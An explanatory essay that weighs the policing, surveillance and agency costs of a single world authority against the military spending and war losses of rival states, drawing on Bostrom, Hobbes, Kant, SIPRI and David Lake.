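# Does a Single World Authority Save Resources? The Costs of Enforcement and Monitoring Compared with the Costs of Rival Powers' Defence

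## What is being compared, and what counts as a cost?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level and no rival can challenge it. Writers on the long-run future discuss singletons because independent powers often fail to solve problems they share. Arms races are the standard example, since each power buys weapons because the others do, and all of them end up poorer without being safer. A single authority would have no rivals to arm against, but it would have to police the whole world. Whether the savings would exceed the cost of that policing is an economic question, separate from the more familiar question of whether a world state would be free or tyrannical.

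In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code. If the code required its followers to favour one another over outsiders, and cheating were easy enough to spot and punish, holdouts would gain by joining, and the code could spread until it coordinated the whole world. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers each provide their own security.

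Bostrom claims that arms races are costly even when no war follows, but that some singletons would also have substantial costs, from extra layers of bureaucracy and the resulting inefficiency. Which costs are larger depends, he writes, on the nature of the singleton, including its government structure and technology, and on how severe the problems are that only a singleton can solve. He also warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, since a machine might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. That is a fair point, but it means that anyone who claims a singleton would save resources has to specify which kind. Bostrom gives no figures for the costs on either side.

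### Hobbes, Kant and the price of a common power

The dispute goes back at least to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which held that people without a common power over them suffer from its absence even when nobody is fighting. Hobbes defined war as a period of known readiness to fight, during which there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". He did not extend the argument to a sovereign over sovereigns. Kings also stand ready to fight, with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but their subjects can still work behind those frontiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* identifies this as the first argument that a world state is unnecessary.

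In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gave more weight than Hobbes to the cost of military rivalry. He argued that standing armies lead states to compete without limit over the size of their forces, and that the cost can make peace more oppressive than a short war, so states attack to escape the burden. Yet he preferred a federation of separate states to a universal monarchy, because laws lose influence as a government's reach grows, and a "soulless despotism" finally sinks into anarchy. Hobbes's view implies that ordinary states already provide most of the gain from government, and that a world government could save little more than the cost of forts and spies. Kant's view implies that a world government would get harder to run as it expanded. The political scientist David Lake has a modern theory of this trade-off. More recently, *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable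 than Many Think* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2025) argues for a world republic.

### The ledger

A comparison needs everything that rivalry costs and a singleton would end on one side, and everything a singleton would have to add on the other:

Net saving = (arms + shields + expected war losses avoided) − (added policing + added surveillance + agency cost + output lost to suppression + residual force)

Every entry in the ledger is an amount per year. Arms are the forces that states keep against one another, on which they now spend trillions of dollars a year. Shields are the purely protective part, such as missile defences, bunkers and fortified borders. Expected war losses are the damage a war would do multiplied by its yearly probability. For illustration, a war that would destroy $100 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year counts as $1 trillion a year. A singleton can still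 have civil wars, and resistance to a world government might make them incessant, according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that goes back to the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz. A singleton's saving on war losses is therefore only the fall in expected losses from all wars, including civil wars.

On the world authority's side, policing covers the police, courts, prisons and domestic troops used to make people obey. Surveillance covers finding out what people are doing, including investigating false alarms. Suppression reduces output when people who could have been working are in prison, or when fear stops people from sharing useful ideas. Residual force is any army the authority still keeps after its last outside rival has gone.

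Agency cost is the least obvious entry. It arises because a person who delegates decisions to an agent cannot count on the agent to share their aims. In *Theory of the Firm*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) define it as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring and controlling the agent, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interest. If an authority pays 3 for auditors to check its road inspectors, the inspectors spend 1 on guarantees, and careless inspection still causes 2 in road damage, the agency cost is 6. Jensen and Meckling wrote about shareholders and managers, but they held that the problem also exists in government bureaus and at every level of an organisation. A world authority would have many levels. In the ledger, monitoring officials goes under agency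 cost and monitoring the public goes under surveillance, so that no inspector is counted twice.

### Rules for filling it in

Rival states also police their own people, so the comparison should count only the added cost of a singleton's police. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, similarly has officials compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if present arrangements continue. If independent states together spend 60 on domestic police and a singleton would spend 75, the added cost is 15. Agency cost should be counted the same way, because every defence ministry already has contractors to audit and colonels to supervise, and much of that work would end if the ministries were abolished.

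An added cost can even be negative. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports the political theorist Daniel Deudney's argument that rulers have always used outside threats, real or imagined, to justify massive taxation, conscription and the suppression of dissent, and that a world government would have no outside threats to use. If Deudney is right, some of today's repression is a cost of rivalry, and a singleton should get credit for ending it. But its rulers could still use secession, terrorism and sabotage as pretexts.

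Transfers need different treatment. Money that a ruler takes from subjects is a loss to them and an equal gain to the ruler, so *The Green Book* lets such payments cancel out. The effort people spend to win or guard the money is still a cost. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, draws on the economist Gordon Tullock to illustrate this with theft. A thief who takes three radios and drops one on the way out has destroyed one radio and moved two. But the chance of stealing radios also draws labour that could have produced something else into burglary and protection against it.

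Posner, writing about monopoly, assumes that firms competing for one keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of winning, in which case the contest uses up the whole prize. Competition for political power could work the same way. If control of the world treasury is worth 10 a year to whoever holds it, the 10 is a transfer, but the claimants might spend up to 10 a year on armed retainers and intrigue. Konrad and Skaperdas, economists who model security as a market with competing lords, find that this competition uses up all the savings from collective protection and can leave people worse off than they would be with no state. That result counts equally against a world of rival states and a singleton whose factions fight over the top post.

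The rule also reduces the agency cost. Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss from the principal's side, so they would count an embezzled payroll in full. In this comparison the stolen money is a transfer, and only the effort of stealing, hiding and guarding it counts as a cost.

### A worked case

Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, offers a model in which transfers and waste appear side by side. Identical people, each with one unit of resources, choose to be producers or predators, and producers divide their resources between making goods and guarding them. A parameter θ measures how effective predators are at taking goods, for a given number of predators and a given amount of guarding. A high θ is the model's nearest equivalent to offense dominance, a state of technology in which attacking is cheaper than defending against the attack. (Defense dominance is the reverse.)

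In the model's equilibrium under anarchy, a fraction θ/(1+θ) of people are predators, and producers spend the same fraction of their resources on guarding. Output per head is then 1/(1+θ)². If a state enforces a common level of guarding slightly above what producers would choose for themselves, predation is no longer worthwhile, everybody produces, and output per head rises to about 1/(1+θ). Producers could not achieve this separately, because each ignores how their own guarding affects other people's decision to become predators. The more effective predation is, the more the state is worth.

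Grossman then hands the state to an elite that maximises its own consumption. With θ = 1, his equations give these results:

| | Producers' resources spent on guarding | Output per head | Consumption of each producer | Elite's consumption, per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| State that serves producers | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| State that serves an elite | 71% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

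The elite's 0.17 is a transfer. The fall in output from 0.50 to 0.29 is a real cost. It occurs because heavy taxes make predation more tempting, so the ruler has to compel more guarding to keep people at work. Output is still about 17 percent higher than under anarchy, but producers consume half as much. Elite rule raises output above the anarchic level only if θ exceeds about 0.62, and it leaves producers better off as well only if θ exceeds about 3.

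The model's assumptions favour the state: deterrence is perfect, taxes cost nothing to collect, and the ruler has no officials to supervise. The model also describes individuals in one closed society, and Grossman is cautious about extending it to a world of many societies. He argues that if states existed only to fight one another, the average citizen would be worse off than in a world without states, even though each society gains by forming a state.

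The elite's row also shows why waste has to be kept separate from moral harm. Suppose one regime keeps order through terror for 1 percent of output, and another does it with courts and appeals for 3 percent. The lower cost is no reason to prefer terror. When a regime jails an engineer, the ledger includes her lost work but not the wrong done to her. Under *The Green Book*, officials describe in words what they cannot express in numbers. The same practice suits this case, because the unpriced harm could outweigh all the other items. As Bostrom puts it, if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, with no rival state to overtake it and nowhere for its people to emigrate. Deaths in war raise the same difficulty on the rival powers' side of the comparison, since lost output is a poor measure of them.

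### Running a singleton and creating one

Bostrom separates the cost of creating a singleton from the cost of its bureaucracy. He thinks the cost of creating one could be high, especially if one nation tried to impose its rule by force on others with significant power. Rousseau had the same worry about an eighteenth-century plan for a federation of Europe's princes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the plan perfectly rational but believed that only a revolution could bring it about, which might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

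The cost of founding the authority can exceed the value of all its later savings. A net saving of $1 trillion a year that lasts forever is worth about $31 trillion today at *The Green Book*'s discount rates (3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent up to year 75 and 2.5 percent after that). That would not make up for a founding war that destroyed $100 trillion. The saving would equal that loss only at a constant discount rate of about 1 percent.

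The comparison excludes founding costs. It compares an ordinary year in a multipolar world with an ordinary year under a settled singleton, so it can show whether living under a singleton would cost less, but not whether a singleton would be worth establishing. Once a singleton exists, its founding cost is sunk, as is the purchase price of the missiles it inherits. Scrapping those missiles saves only the cost of crews, upkeep and replacements.

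## How much do rival states spend on security today?

States spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which compiles the figure from national budgets. That is 2.5 percent of world GDP, or $352 a person, and 2025 was the eleventh year of growth in a row. The United States, China, Russia, Germany and India account for 58 percent of the total. Most budgets do not separate spending on offensive weapons from spending on defences against them, so the total has to cover both.

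According to SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions*, weapons and other specifically military equipment, including the research behind them, generally take no more than a third of military spending. Pay and benefits are usually the largest item. Disarmament would therefore mostly free up labour, which is also the main resource a police force uses.

The total is probably a little low. SIPRI leaves out civil defence, such as public shelters, and its regional totals exclude North Korea, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates. Iran also pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes outside its official military budget. SIPRI omits veterans' benefits too, but this suits the comparison because a world authority would still owe them.

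### Adding the police

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) estimates spending on armies and police forces in 2025 in the same units, so the two can be compared. The institute, a think tank based in Sydney, puts total world output at about $208 trillion in those units, and the last column shows spending as a share of that total.

| | Direct cost in 2025, billions of purchasing-power dollars | Share of world output |
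|---|---|---|
| Military | 4,726 | 2.3% |
| Internal security | 3,175 | 1.5% |
| Private security | 758 | 0.4% |

Internal security means police, law courts, prisons and other public safety services. The institute takes its figures for this spending from the International Monetary Fund's government finance statistics, according to its website, Vision of Humanity. Private security covers guards, bodyguards and similar services provided by businesses.

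The institute's military figure is 64 percent higher than SIPRI's, mainly because the two convert currencies differently. SIPRI uses market exchange rates, while the institute uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. A wage that is tiny in dollars may still buy a full year of a soldier's work. When SIPRI tested the effect on 2014 data, using purchasing power parity raised the measured military spending of the median developing or transition country by a factor of 2.13. For most long-established rich countries, it slightly lowered measured spending relative to the United States.

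SIPRI prefers market rates because purchasing-power rates reflect the prices of mainly civilian goods. Conscripts probably cost less than those rates imply, and advanced weapons cost much more, so using them to compare armies calls for caution. Purchasing-power figures are more useful for comparing armies with police, because both consist largely of people on local wages, and a world authority would hire its police in the same labour markets.

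The Institute for Economics & Peace also publishes totals of $9.5 trillion for the military and $6.4 trillion for internal security, exactly double the direct costs. It doubles them because it assumes that each dollar saved on containing violence would generate another dollar of economic activity (a "multiplier" of one). The institute reasons that money spent on schools or business investment has stronger knock-on effects than money spent on soldiers.

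This comparison should exclude the doubled totals. The cost of employing a soldier is the value of what that person would otherwise have produced, and a market wage already measures it. The doubling adds a guess about stimulus, and the institute concedes that the size of the effect is hard to measure. The same multiplier would apply to every additional police officer that a singleton hired. Doubling both budgets leaves their ratio unchanged but makes any saving look twice as big.

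The institute's country figures seem to include the multiplier too. It lists American military spending at $1,874 billion, nearly twice SIPRI's $954 billion, and the choice of exchange rate cannot explain the gap because both systems use the dollar as their unit. Halving the institute's figure for India gives $348 billion, against $92 billion at market rates, which shows how much the conversion matters for a poorer country. The figure for North Korea is hard to believe, because even after halving it comes to about $8,500 a person. The institute puts the country's military spending at 24 percent of GDP, which would imply an average income of about $35,000. If that estimate is part of the world total, the $4,726 billion is perhaps 5 percent too high.

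### Is it the arming or the fighting that costs more?

The savings from a single world authority would also include the losses from any wars it prevented. In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton estimate that from 1960 to 2008 arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war. War is far more destructive while it lasts, but arming cost more in total because nearly every state arms nearly every year.

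Including deaths in a total measured in dollars requires putting a dollar value on a life. Economists infer one from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and the extra money consumers spend on safer products. Across countries, this "value of a statistical life" is roughly 150 times GDP per head, and Coe and Dalton apply that multiple to the home country of each person killed. A death counts as $300,000 in a country where GDP per head is $2,000, and as $9 million where it is $60,000. They defend the difference as a reflection of how people and governments in each place trade money against risk. This method also makes wars in poor countries add little to the total, which a reader who values lives equally will not accept.

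One estimate of the cost of arming uses military spending, which is considered a lower bound. A government that conscripts soldiers pays them less than their work is worth, and the shortfall does not appear in the budget. The taxes that pay for an army also draw capital away from productive investment.

War is harder to cost, because for most conflicts the only usable figure is an estimate of battle deaths. Coe and Dalton therefore scale up from the deaths:

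Cost of a war to one side = battle deaths × value of a life × α

Here α is the ratio of the war's full cost, including civilian deaths, injuries, ruined buildings and lost production, to the cost of the battle deaths alone. They know of full cost estimates for only four cases: the United States in Afghanistan and in Iraq, and Iran and Iraq in their war of the 1980s. So far they have calculated α for two of these: 9.8 for Iraq in the 1980s and 34.3 for the United States in Iraq.

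Coe and Dalton argue that the multiplier should rise with income because richer countries fight with more equipment and fewer soldiers. The American, Iranian and Iraqi forces all had unusually advanced equipment for their countries' income, so their multipliers should be higher than those of most comparable countries. Applying them to other countries therefore gives an upper bound on the cost of war. Coe and Dalton do this in two ways. In the first, they draw a straight line between the known values. In the second, which is less favourable to their conclusion, they give every country poorer than Iran and Iraq the Iraqi multiplier and every richer country the American one. Under this "step" method, a country with a GDP per head of $2,000 that loses 1,000 soldiers suffers losses of $300 million from battle deaths and about $2.9 billion in total.

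Some military spending happens only because a war is on. Coe and Dalton first count all of it as arming, then move part of it to the cost of war. They move all the wartime spending of states fighting for survival, and 5, 20 or 40 percent of the wartime spending of states in limited wars. The table shows the ratio of the cost of arming to the cost of war. Each range reflects uncertainty about which countries the dead came from.

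| | All military spending counts as arming | War-induced spending counts as war (40% in limited wars) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line method | 2.95–3.49 | 1.91–2.18 |
| Step method | 1.94–2.24 | 1.09–1.23 |

The headline claim of "at least three times" roughly fits only the top left cell, where the range starts slightly below three. On the least favourable assumptions, arming cost only 9 to 23 percent more than war. Arming cost more than war in every cell, even though the method strongly tends to overstate the cost of war.

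The margin for error is smaller than Coe and Dalton suggest. They report that under the step method both known multipliers would have to be four times too low to reverse the finding. But their estimate of war costs rises in proportion to the multipliers, so war would be the more expensive if both were too low by a factor of just over two. They call the finding tentative because it depends on a few cases and on an assumption about α that they cannot test directly.

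### The war that did not happen

A more serious problem here is that Coe and Dalton add up the wars that took place, whereas the ledger counts expected losses. Their total includes nothing for a nuclear war between the superpowers, because none occurred between 1960 and 2008, but the danger of one was a cost of rivalry in each of those years.

Their own valuation puts an average life at about $2.1 million, given the world GDP per head of about $14,000 that SIPRI's figures imply. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would cost about $2,100 trillion in deaths alone. If the probability of such a war were 0.14 percent a year, or roughly one in 700, the expected annual loss would equal the world's military spending in 2025.

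Nobody knows whether the true probability is higher or lower than that, and half a century without a nuclear war is weak evidence either way. If the risk had been 0.14 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for those 49 years would have been over 90 percent. Even at 1 percent a year, it would have been about 61 percent. Coe and Dalton's result therefore supports the claim that arming cost more than the wars of that period, but not the claim that it costs more than the risk of war.

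Spending on arms may also affect losses from war. If nuclear weapons deterred a third world war, some of that spending produced the low war losses that make arming look expensive by comparison. Coe and Dalton think that, overall, arming makes war more likely. Two rivals can reduce their forces together without changing the balance between them, while high levels of arms make peace more expensive and so make war more tempting. They leave this effect out of their figures, and including it would strengthen their conclusion. Believers in nuclear deterrence would disagree, and Coe and Dalton's data cannot settle the question.

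Estimates based on economic growth put the cost of even ordinary wars much higher. In *The global economic burden of violent conflict*, De Groot, Bozzoli and colleagues compare the growth of 190 countries from 1970 to 2014 in years with and without conflict. They rate each conflict's intensity from zero to ten and find that each extra point takes about 0.9 percent off the host country's growth for the year. They also allow for after-effects and for fighting up to 1,000 kilometres beyond a country's borders. They estimate that world GDP in 2014 would have been 12 percent higher without any violent conflict since 1970. That is about five times the share of GDP that the world spends on its militaries.

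The two results differ largely because lost growth accumulates. A country that loses 2 percent of its output to a war in 1975, and never catches up, is still poorer in 2014. Coe and Dalton mainly count the damage each war does at the time. They treat military spending the same way, although money spent on tanks in 1975 could not be invested either. The two results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, but they leave the cost of war very uncertain.

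Much of that 12 percent would not count as a saving for a singleton. De Groot and colleagues find that civil conflicts were by far the most costly kind, and a world government could still have rebellions. But some civil wars depend on outside rivals. The Institute for Economics & Peace finds that civil wars with foreign involvement have increased by more than 175 percent since 2010 and account for almost all of the recent growth in the number of conflicts. In most cases the foreign state is helping a government against rebels, so it is hard to say how many of these wars would end without foreign states.

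### The break-even sum

Leaving war losses aside, a singleton could increase spending on policing by as much as it saved on the military without spending more overall than states do now. If it cut the $4,726 billion spent on the military each year by 80 percent, keeping the rest for a residual force, it would save about $3,780 billion a year. Spending on internal security, now $3,175 billion, would have to rise by about 119 percent to use up that saving. If the singleton could cut military spending by only half, a rise of about 74 percent would be enough.

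| Cut in military spending | Yearly saving, $ billion | Internal security spending that would use it up, $ billion | Rise from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,780 | 6,960 | 119% |
| 50% | 2,360 | 5,540 | 74% |
| 20% | 950 | 4,120 | 30% |

Each 10 percent cut in military spending pays for an increase of about 15 percent in internal security spending. Removing the doubtful North Korean figure lowers the 119 percent figure to about 113 percent. The increase has to cover all the other costs that a singleton would add, including those outside police budgets.

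Existing countries offer a rough guide to what a world authority might spend on internal security. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Economic Value of Peace 2021* (2021) groups countries by how peaceful they are and finds that in 2019 the most peaceful group spent an average of 1.6 percent of GDP on internal security, while the least peaceful spent 3.2 percent. If a world authority spent 1.6 percent of today's world output, the cost of internal security would rise by only about 5 percent. At 3.2 percent, it would rise by about 109 percent, to some $6,600 billion. That increase would use up nearly all the saving from an 80 percent military cut and would be well over the saving from a 50 percent cut.

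A world authority might have to spend more than the higher figure, or spend the money very differently, because the least peaceful countries do not achieve good order with what they spend. In the same study, 53 percent of their people lacked confidence in the courts and 43 percent lacked confidence in the police. Spending can also rise sharply within a single state. The institute estimates that China's internal security costs rose by 88 percent between 2007 and 2019, though its economy also grew fast over those years.

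### How far the sum can be trusted

Most police work deals with burglary, assault, traffic and other ordinary crime, and would exist under either rival states or a single authority. This makes the break-even figures more favourable to a singleton than they may first appear. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of internal security spending, about $320 billion, goes on protecting governments against organised political threats. With an 80 percent military cut, the authority could increase that part nearly thirteenfold before it had spent the saving, without expanding ordinary policing.

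Some military work would also continue. Nigeria raised its military spending by 55 percent in 2025 as insurgencies worsened, and Somalia has built up its army to fight the Islamist group al-Shabab. A world authority would inherit both conflicts. The sums are small for now, since SIPRI attributes only 0.8 percent of world military spending to all of sub-Saharan Africa. The great powers have the big budgets, and rivalry explains much more of their spending. Conscription, by contrast, makes budgets understate the possible savings, because an army of underpaid conscripts costs its society more than its budget shows.

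The saving credited to a singleton also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Coe and Dalton conclude that rival states should negotiate limits on conventional forces, which make up most of the world's military spending. They do not propose a world government. If treaties could halve military spending, a singleton that cut it by 80 percent would save only 30 percentage points more, worth about $1,420 billion a year. A 45 percent rise in internal security costs would then cancel its advantage. Rivals have seldom managed such treaties, and Coe and Dalton note that checking compliance can be difficult without exposing a country's defences. Still, anyone who credits a singleton with the entire saving is assuming that rivals could never obtain part of it by agreement.

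Future rivals could also spend more than states do today. Ukraine spent 3.7 percent of its GDP on its military in 2016 and an estimated 40 percent in 2025, which was 63 percent of all its government spending. NATO members, though not fighting a war of their own, have agreed to raise their target for defence and related spending from 2 percent of GDP to 5 percent by 2035. According to a report by the UN Secretary-General, world military spending could reach $4.7 trillion to $6.6 trillion by 2035 if current trends persist, which is 1.6 to 2.3 times the 2025 total. If internal security spending stayed at its current level, an 80 percent military cut would then pay for increasing it by about 190 to 270 percent. Police budgets would probably grow too, so the cut would pay for a smaller percentage increase.

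SIPRI publishes no forecasts of its own, because it considers them too dependent on economic and political events to be reliable. New weapons could raise or lower military spending and could also change the cost of policing.

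## Why might one authority be cheaper than many, or dearer?

Rival states buy weapons even when none of them wants a war. The political scientist James Fearon modelled why in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In his model, states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, and no higher authority can enforce their promises. Two states would both be richer if both disarmed, but each would then be tempted to conquer the other, because a small, quick build-up would be enough. Each state therefore has to keep enough weapons to make an attack unprofitable for the other.

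In simplified form, with every term a yearly amount, peace lasts as long as this relation holds for each state:

Own output − arms ≥ (chance of winning an attack × output of both states) − cost of attacking

Suppose that each state produces 100 a year and that attacking costs the equivalent of 20 a year. If each spends 10 on arms, each keeps 90, and peace lasts if an attacker's chance of winning is no more than 55 percent. Without arms each would keep 100, but an attack on an unarmed neighbour would almost certainly succeed and be worth about 180. So the two states go on spending 20 a year between them on weapons they never use. But if arms cost each state more than 20, each would keep less than 80, and a war between equals, worth 80 to each side, would look better than peace.

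This version assumes that the conqueror collects the loser's whole output without paying for any police. Suppose instead that holding the conquered country costs 40 a year. One authority would then have 160 left, while two armed rivals have 180. Conquest would also be less tempting. With the same arms, peace would last until an attacker's chance of winning passed 69 percent, so the rivals could manage with fewer weapons. High costs of control therefore weaken the case for a single authority both by making its rule more expensive and by making rivalry cheaper.

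The cost of rivalry depends partly on military technology. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also models two states that choose their arms and decide whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so they do worst somewhere in the middle. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make the others less safe, and that they almost invariably respond by competing. If he is right, rivals will seldom save much by agreement, and the alternative to a singleton is expensive.

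### The price of control

David Lake's theory puts a price on control. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, places security relations between states on a scale that runs from alliance to empire. A state's place on the scale depends on who holds the "rights of residual control", meaning the right to decide whatever the agreement between the two states does not cover. Allies each keep that right. Lake (2001), in *Beyond Anarchy*, describes the steps in between:

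- In a sphere of influence, the dominant state stops the subordinate from making security arrangements with anyone else.
- A protectorate hands over its foreign and defence policy, as the Federated States of Micronesia has done to the United States.
- In an informal empire, the dominant state also controls much of the subordinate's domestic policy, though the subordinate still deals with other countries as a sovereign state.
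- In a full empire, the subordinate has no independent standing and cannot sign treaties in its own name.

Two costs determine how far up the scale a dominant state goes. One is the expected cost of opportunism, which is the chance that a partner misbehaves multiplied by the damage if it does. A partner can skimp on its share of the work, desert in a crisis, start a war and drag the others in, or threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. This cost falls as the dominant state gains control, because a subordinate with fewer decisions to make has fewer ways to misbehave.

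Governance costs rise as the dominant state takes more control. It has to compensate subordinates for the freedom they give up, limit its own power so that they need not fear exploitation, or force them to obey. It also has more to monitor. Wikisum's *Lake*, a student summary of the 1996 article, explains this by analogy with a company that needs parts. The company can buy them as needed, sign a long-term contract or take over the supplier. A takeover prevents the supplier from holding up production to demand a higher price, but the company then has to manage a factory.

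An invented example shows how the two costs interact. The degree of control, h, runs from 0 for no control to 3 for near-full empire. The cost of opportunism is 4e^(−h), which falls quickly at first and then levels off, while governance cost is 0.5h², which rises faster and faster. The last two columns show the same calculation with governance cost reduced to a tenth, 0.05h².

| Control, h | Cost of opportunism | Governance cost | Total | Cheap governance | Total with cheap governance |
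|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| 2.7 | 0.27 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

At the original price of governance, moderate control (about h = 1.2) costs the least, and near-total control costs more than no control. When governance is cheap, the lowest cost is at about h = 2.7, and near-total control costs only slightly more.

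More dangerous partners would have a similar effect on the choice. If opportunism cost ten times as much and governance cost the same as before, the minimum would also be at about 2.7, because its position depends only on the ratio between the two costs. But the total cost there would be 6.3 instead of 0.63. Strict control can therefore be the best option when partners are dangerous, but it is inexpensive only when governance is cheap.

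Whether a singleton saves resources also depends on what it replaces. In the example, the governance coefficient has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.42 for control of 3 to cost less than no control, but to about 0.033 for it to cost less than every looser arrangement. An argument that a world authority would cost less than anarchy therefore does not show that it would cost less than a good set of alliances and treaties. The functions are made up, so the size of the gap applies only to this example, but with any costs that behave as Lake describes, it is at least as hard for control of 3 to cost less than every looser arrangement as to cost less than no control.

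### Washington's alliance and Moscow's empire

Lake applies the theory to the two superpowers after 1945. Both wanted to defend themselves well forward in Europe, but the United States formed an alliance, NATO, while the Soviet Union built an informal empire.

Opportunism by allies was a greater danger for Moscow than for Washington. Moscow's plan depended on an unbroken line of buffer states, so a single defection would have opened a gap for an invader. Any one of those states could therefore have demanded large concessions for staying. The United States had allies from Germany to the British Isles and planned to fall back gradually if attacked, so no single ally could ruin its strategy. When France left NATO's command structure in 1966, the alliance's defence plans barely changed.

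Governance was also cheaper for Moscow. The Red Army had fought essentially alone in the east and occupied most of the region during the war against Germany, so Moscow had already borne the cost of conquest. It then installed rulers with little support at home. Lake argues that their unpopularity helped the Soviet Union, because they needed its backing to stay in power and so followed its guidance without close supervision. To get the same control in Western Europe, Washington would have had to coerce governments that had just fought on its side.

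The looser order still had some waste. Britain and France built their own nuclear arsenals because they did not want to rely entirely on American weapons. Lake considers these arsenals politically important but militarily negligible. A single authority would have no reason to pay for such duplicates.

The Soviet arrangement became more expensive with time. By one estimate that Lake cites, Moscow took nearly $1 billion a year out of Eastern Europe until 1956. By the 1980s it was subsidising the region by about $17 billion a year. *The Empire Strikes Back* (Bunce 1985) traces part of the change to a decision in the late 1960s to reopen the bloc to world markets, which was supposed to relieve its economic troubles. During the 1970s the Eastern European states came to depend more on both the West, for markets and capital, and the Soviet Union. Costs could rise in the same way under a settled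 singleton, which would also start with its founding costs already paid. Low governance costs in its first decade would therefore be weak evidence that they would still be low in its fifth.

The $1 billion and the $17 billion are both transfers, so neither should be counted as a resource cost as it stands. The real costs were the garrisons, the police and whatever output the bloc lost through bad planning and fear. Lake's theory predicts which arrangement a dominant state will choose based on its own costs. If that state can make its subjects bear part of the expense, it may choose more control than would minimise the total cost to everyone.

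Outsiders also spent more on defence. In January 1948 President Truman asked for $9.8 billion in new military spending authority. After communists seized power in Czechoslovakia that February, with Soviet backing, Congress approved $13.9 billion, about 42 percent more than he had requested. When the West founded NATO a year later, the Soviet Union raised its defence spending by about 20 percent. Lake treats the larger American increase as a sign that the stricter Soviet hierarchy alarmed its rivals more. The mechanism is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it, since the governments could have reacted differently for many other reasons.

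A singleton would have no outsiders to alarm, so it would avoid this cost, but it would also lose much of the benefit of pooling forces. In Lake's theory, states pool their forces because joint defence is cheaper than separate defence, and the larger the saving, the more control a dominant state is willing to pay for. Without an outside enemy, the members of a world order would have only one another to guard against. A province could still break away and rearm, and the cost of opportunism would then be the cost of secession and civil war. That cost might be very large, but the theory offers no way to measure it in advance. Wikisum reports that Lake expected the theory to be hard to test, partly because researchers can observe only the arrangement that states chose, not the costs of those they rejected.

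### Do subordinate states spend less?

One of the theory's more easily checked predictions is that states protected by a dominant power should need smaller armies. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, finds that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than states outside them.

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, explains the design of Lake's study and reruns the analysis on his data. Lake measured how much authority the United States had over each country between 1950 and 2000. His index of security hierarchy combines American troops per head of the local population with how exclusively the country relies on the United States for its alliances. A separate index of economic hierarchy combines trade dependence on the United States with how closely the country ties its monetary policy to America's. Only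 security hierarchy was associated with lower defence spending.

The rerun in *Rules and Enforcement* controls for income, democracy, military capability, other alliances and current disputes. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46 on a logarithmic scale, so a country one tenth of a point higher on the index spends a share of GDP on defence that is about 14 percent smaller, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 22 percent given sampling error. Countries under more American security authority also started fewer military disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year falls from as much as 8 percent at the bottom of the index to below 1 percent at scores between 2 and 3, though few countries score that high.

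These are correlations, and the United States did not station its troops at random. Some countries may have accepted American authority because they already preferred small armies. The pattern also varies with how researchers measure the American presence. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) find that NATO allies spend more on defence when the United States has more troops in their region. This may be because a large deployment is a sign of a dangerous region, or because it makes an ally's own forces more useful.

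Even if subordinate states save money because of the relationship, the world saves only if the dominant state's extra spending is smaller than their savings. According to the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank critical of American alliances, the allies of the United States produce roughly 36 percent of world output but account for 24 percent of world military spending. If they spent at the world's average rate, they would add 12 percent to the present world total. The United States accounted for about 33 percent of that total in 2025. So if a little over a third of American military spending exists to protect allies, that spending cancels the allies' entire saving. The Cato Institute describes the alliances as transfers from American taxpayers to allied ones, which would make the net saving about zero.

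That sum is rough, and the allies' shortfall has probably shrunk. Defence spending by Canada and the European members of NATO has grown by more than 50 percent since 2022, according to CSIS's *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing*. It is also unclear what the allies would spend without a protector. World totals cannot settle the question either. A blog post, *The Security Benefits of Hegemony*, calls them a superficial indicator because a dominant power's effect varies by relationship and region.

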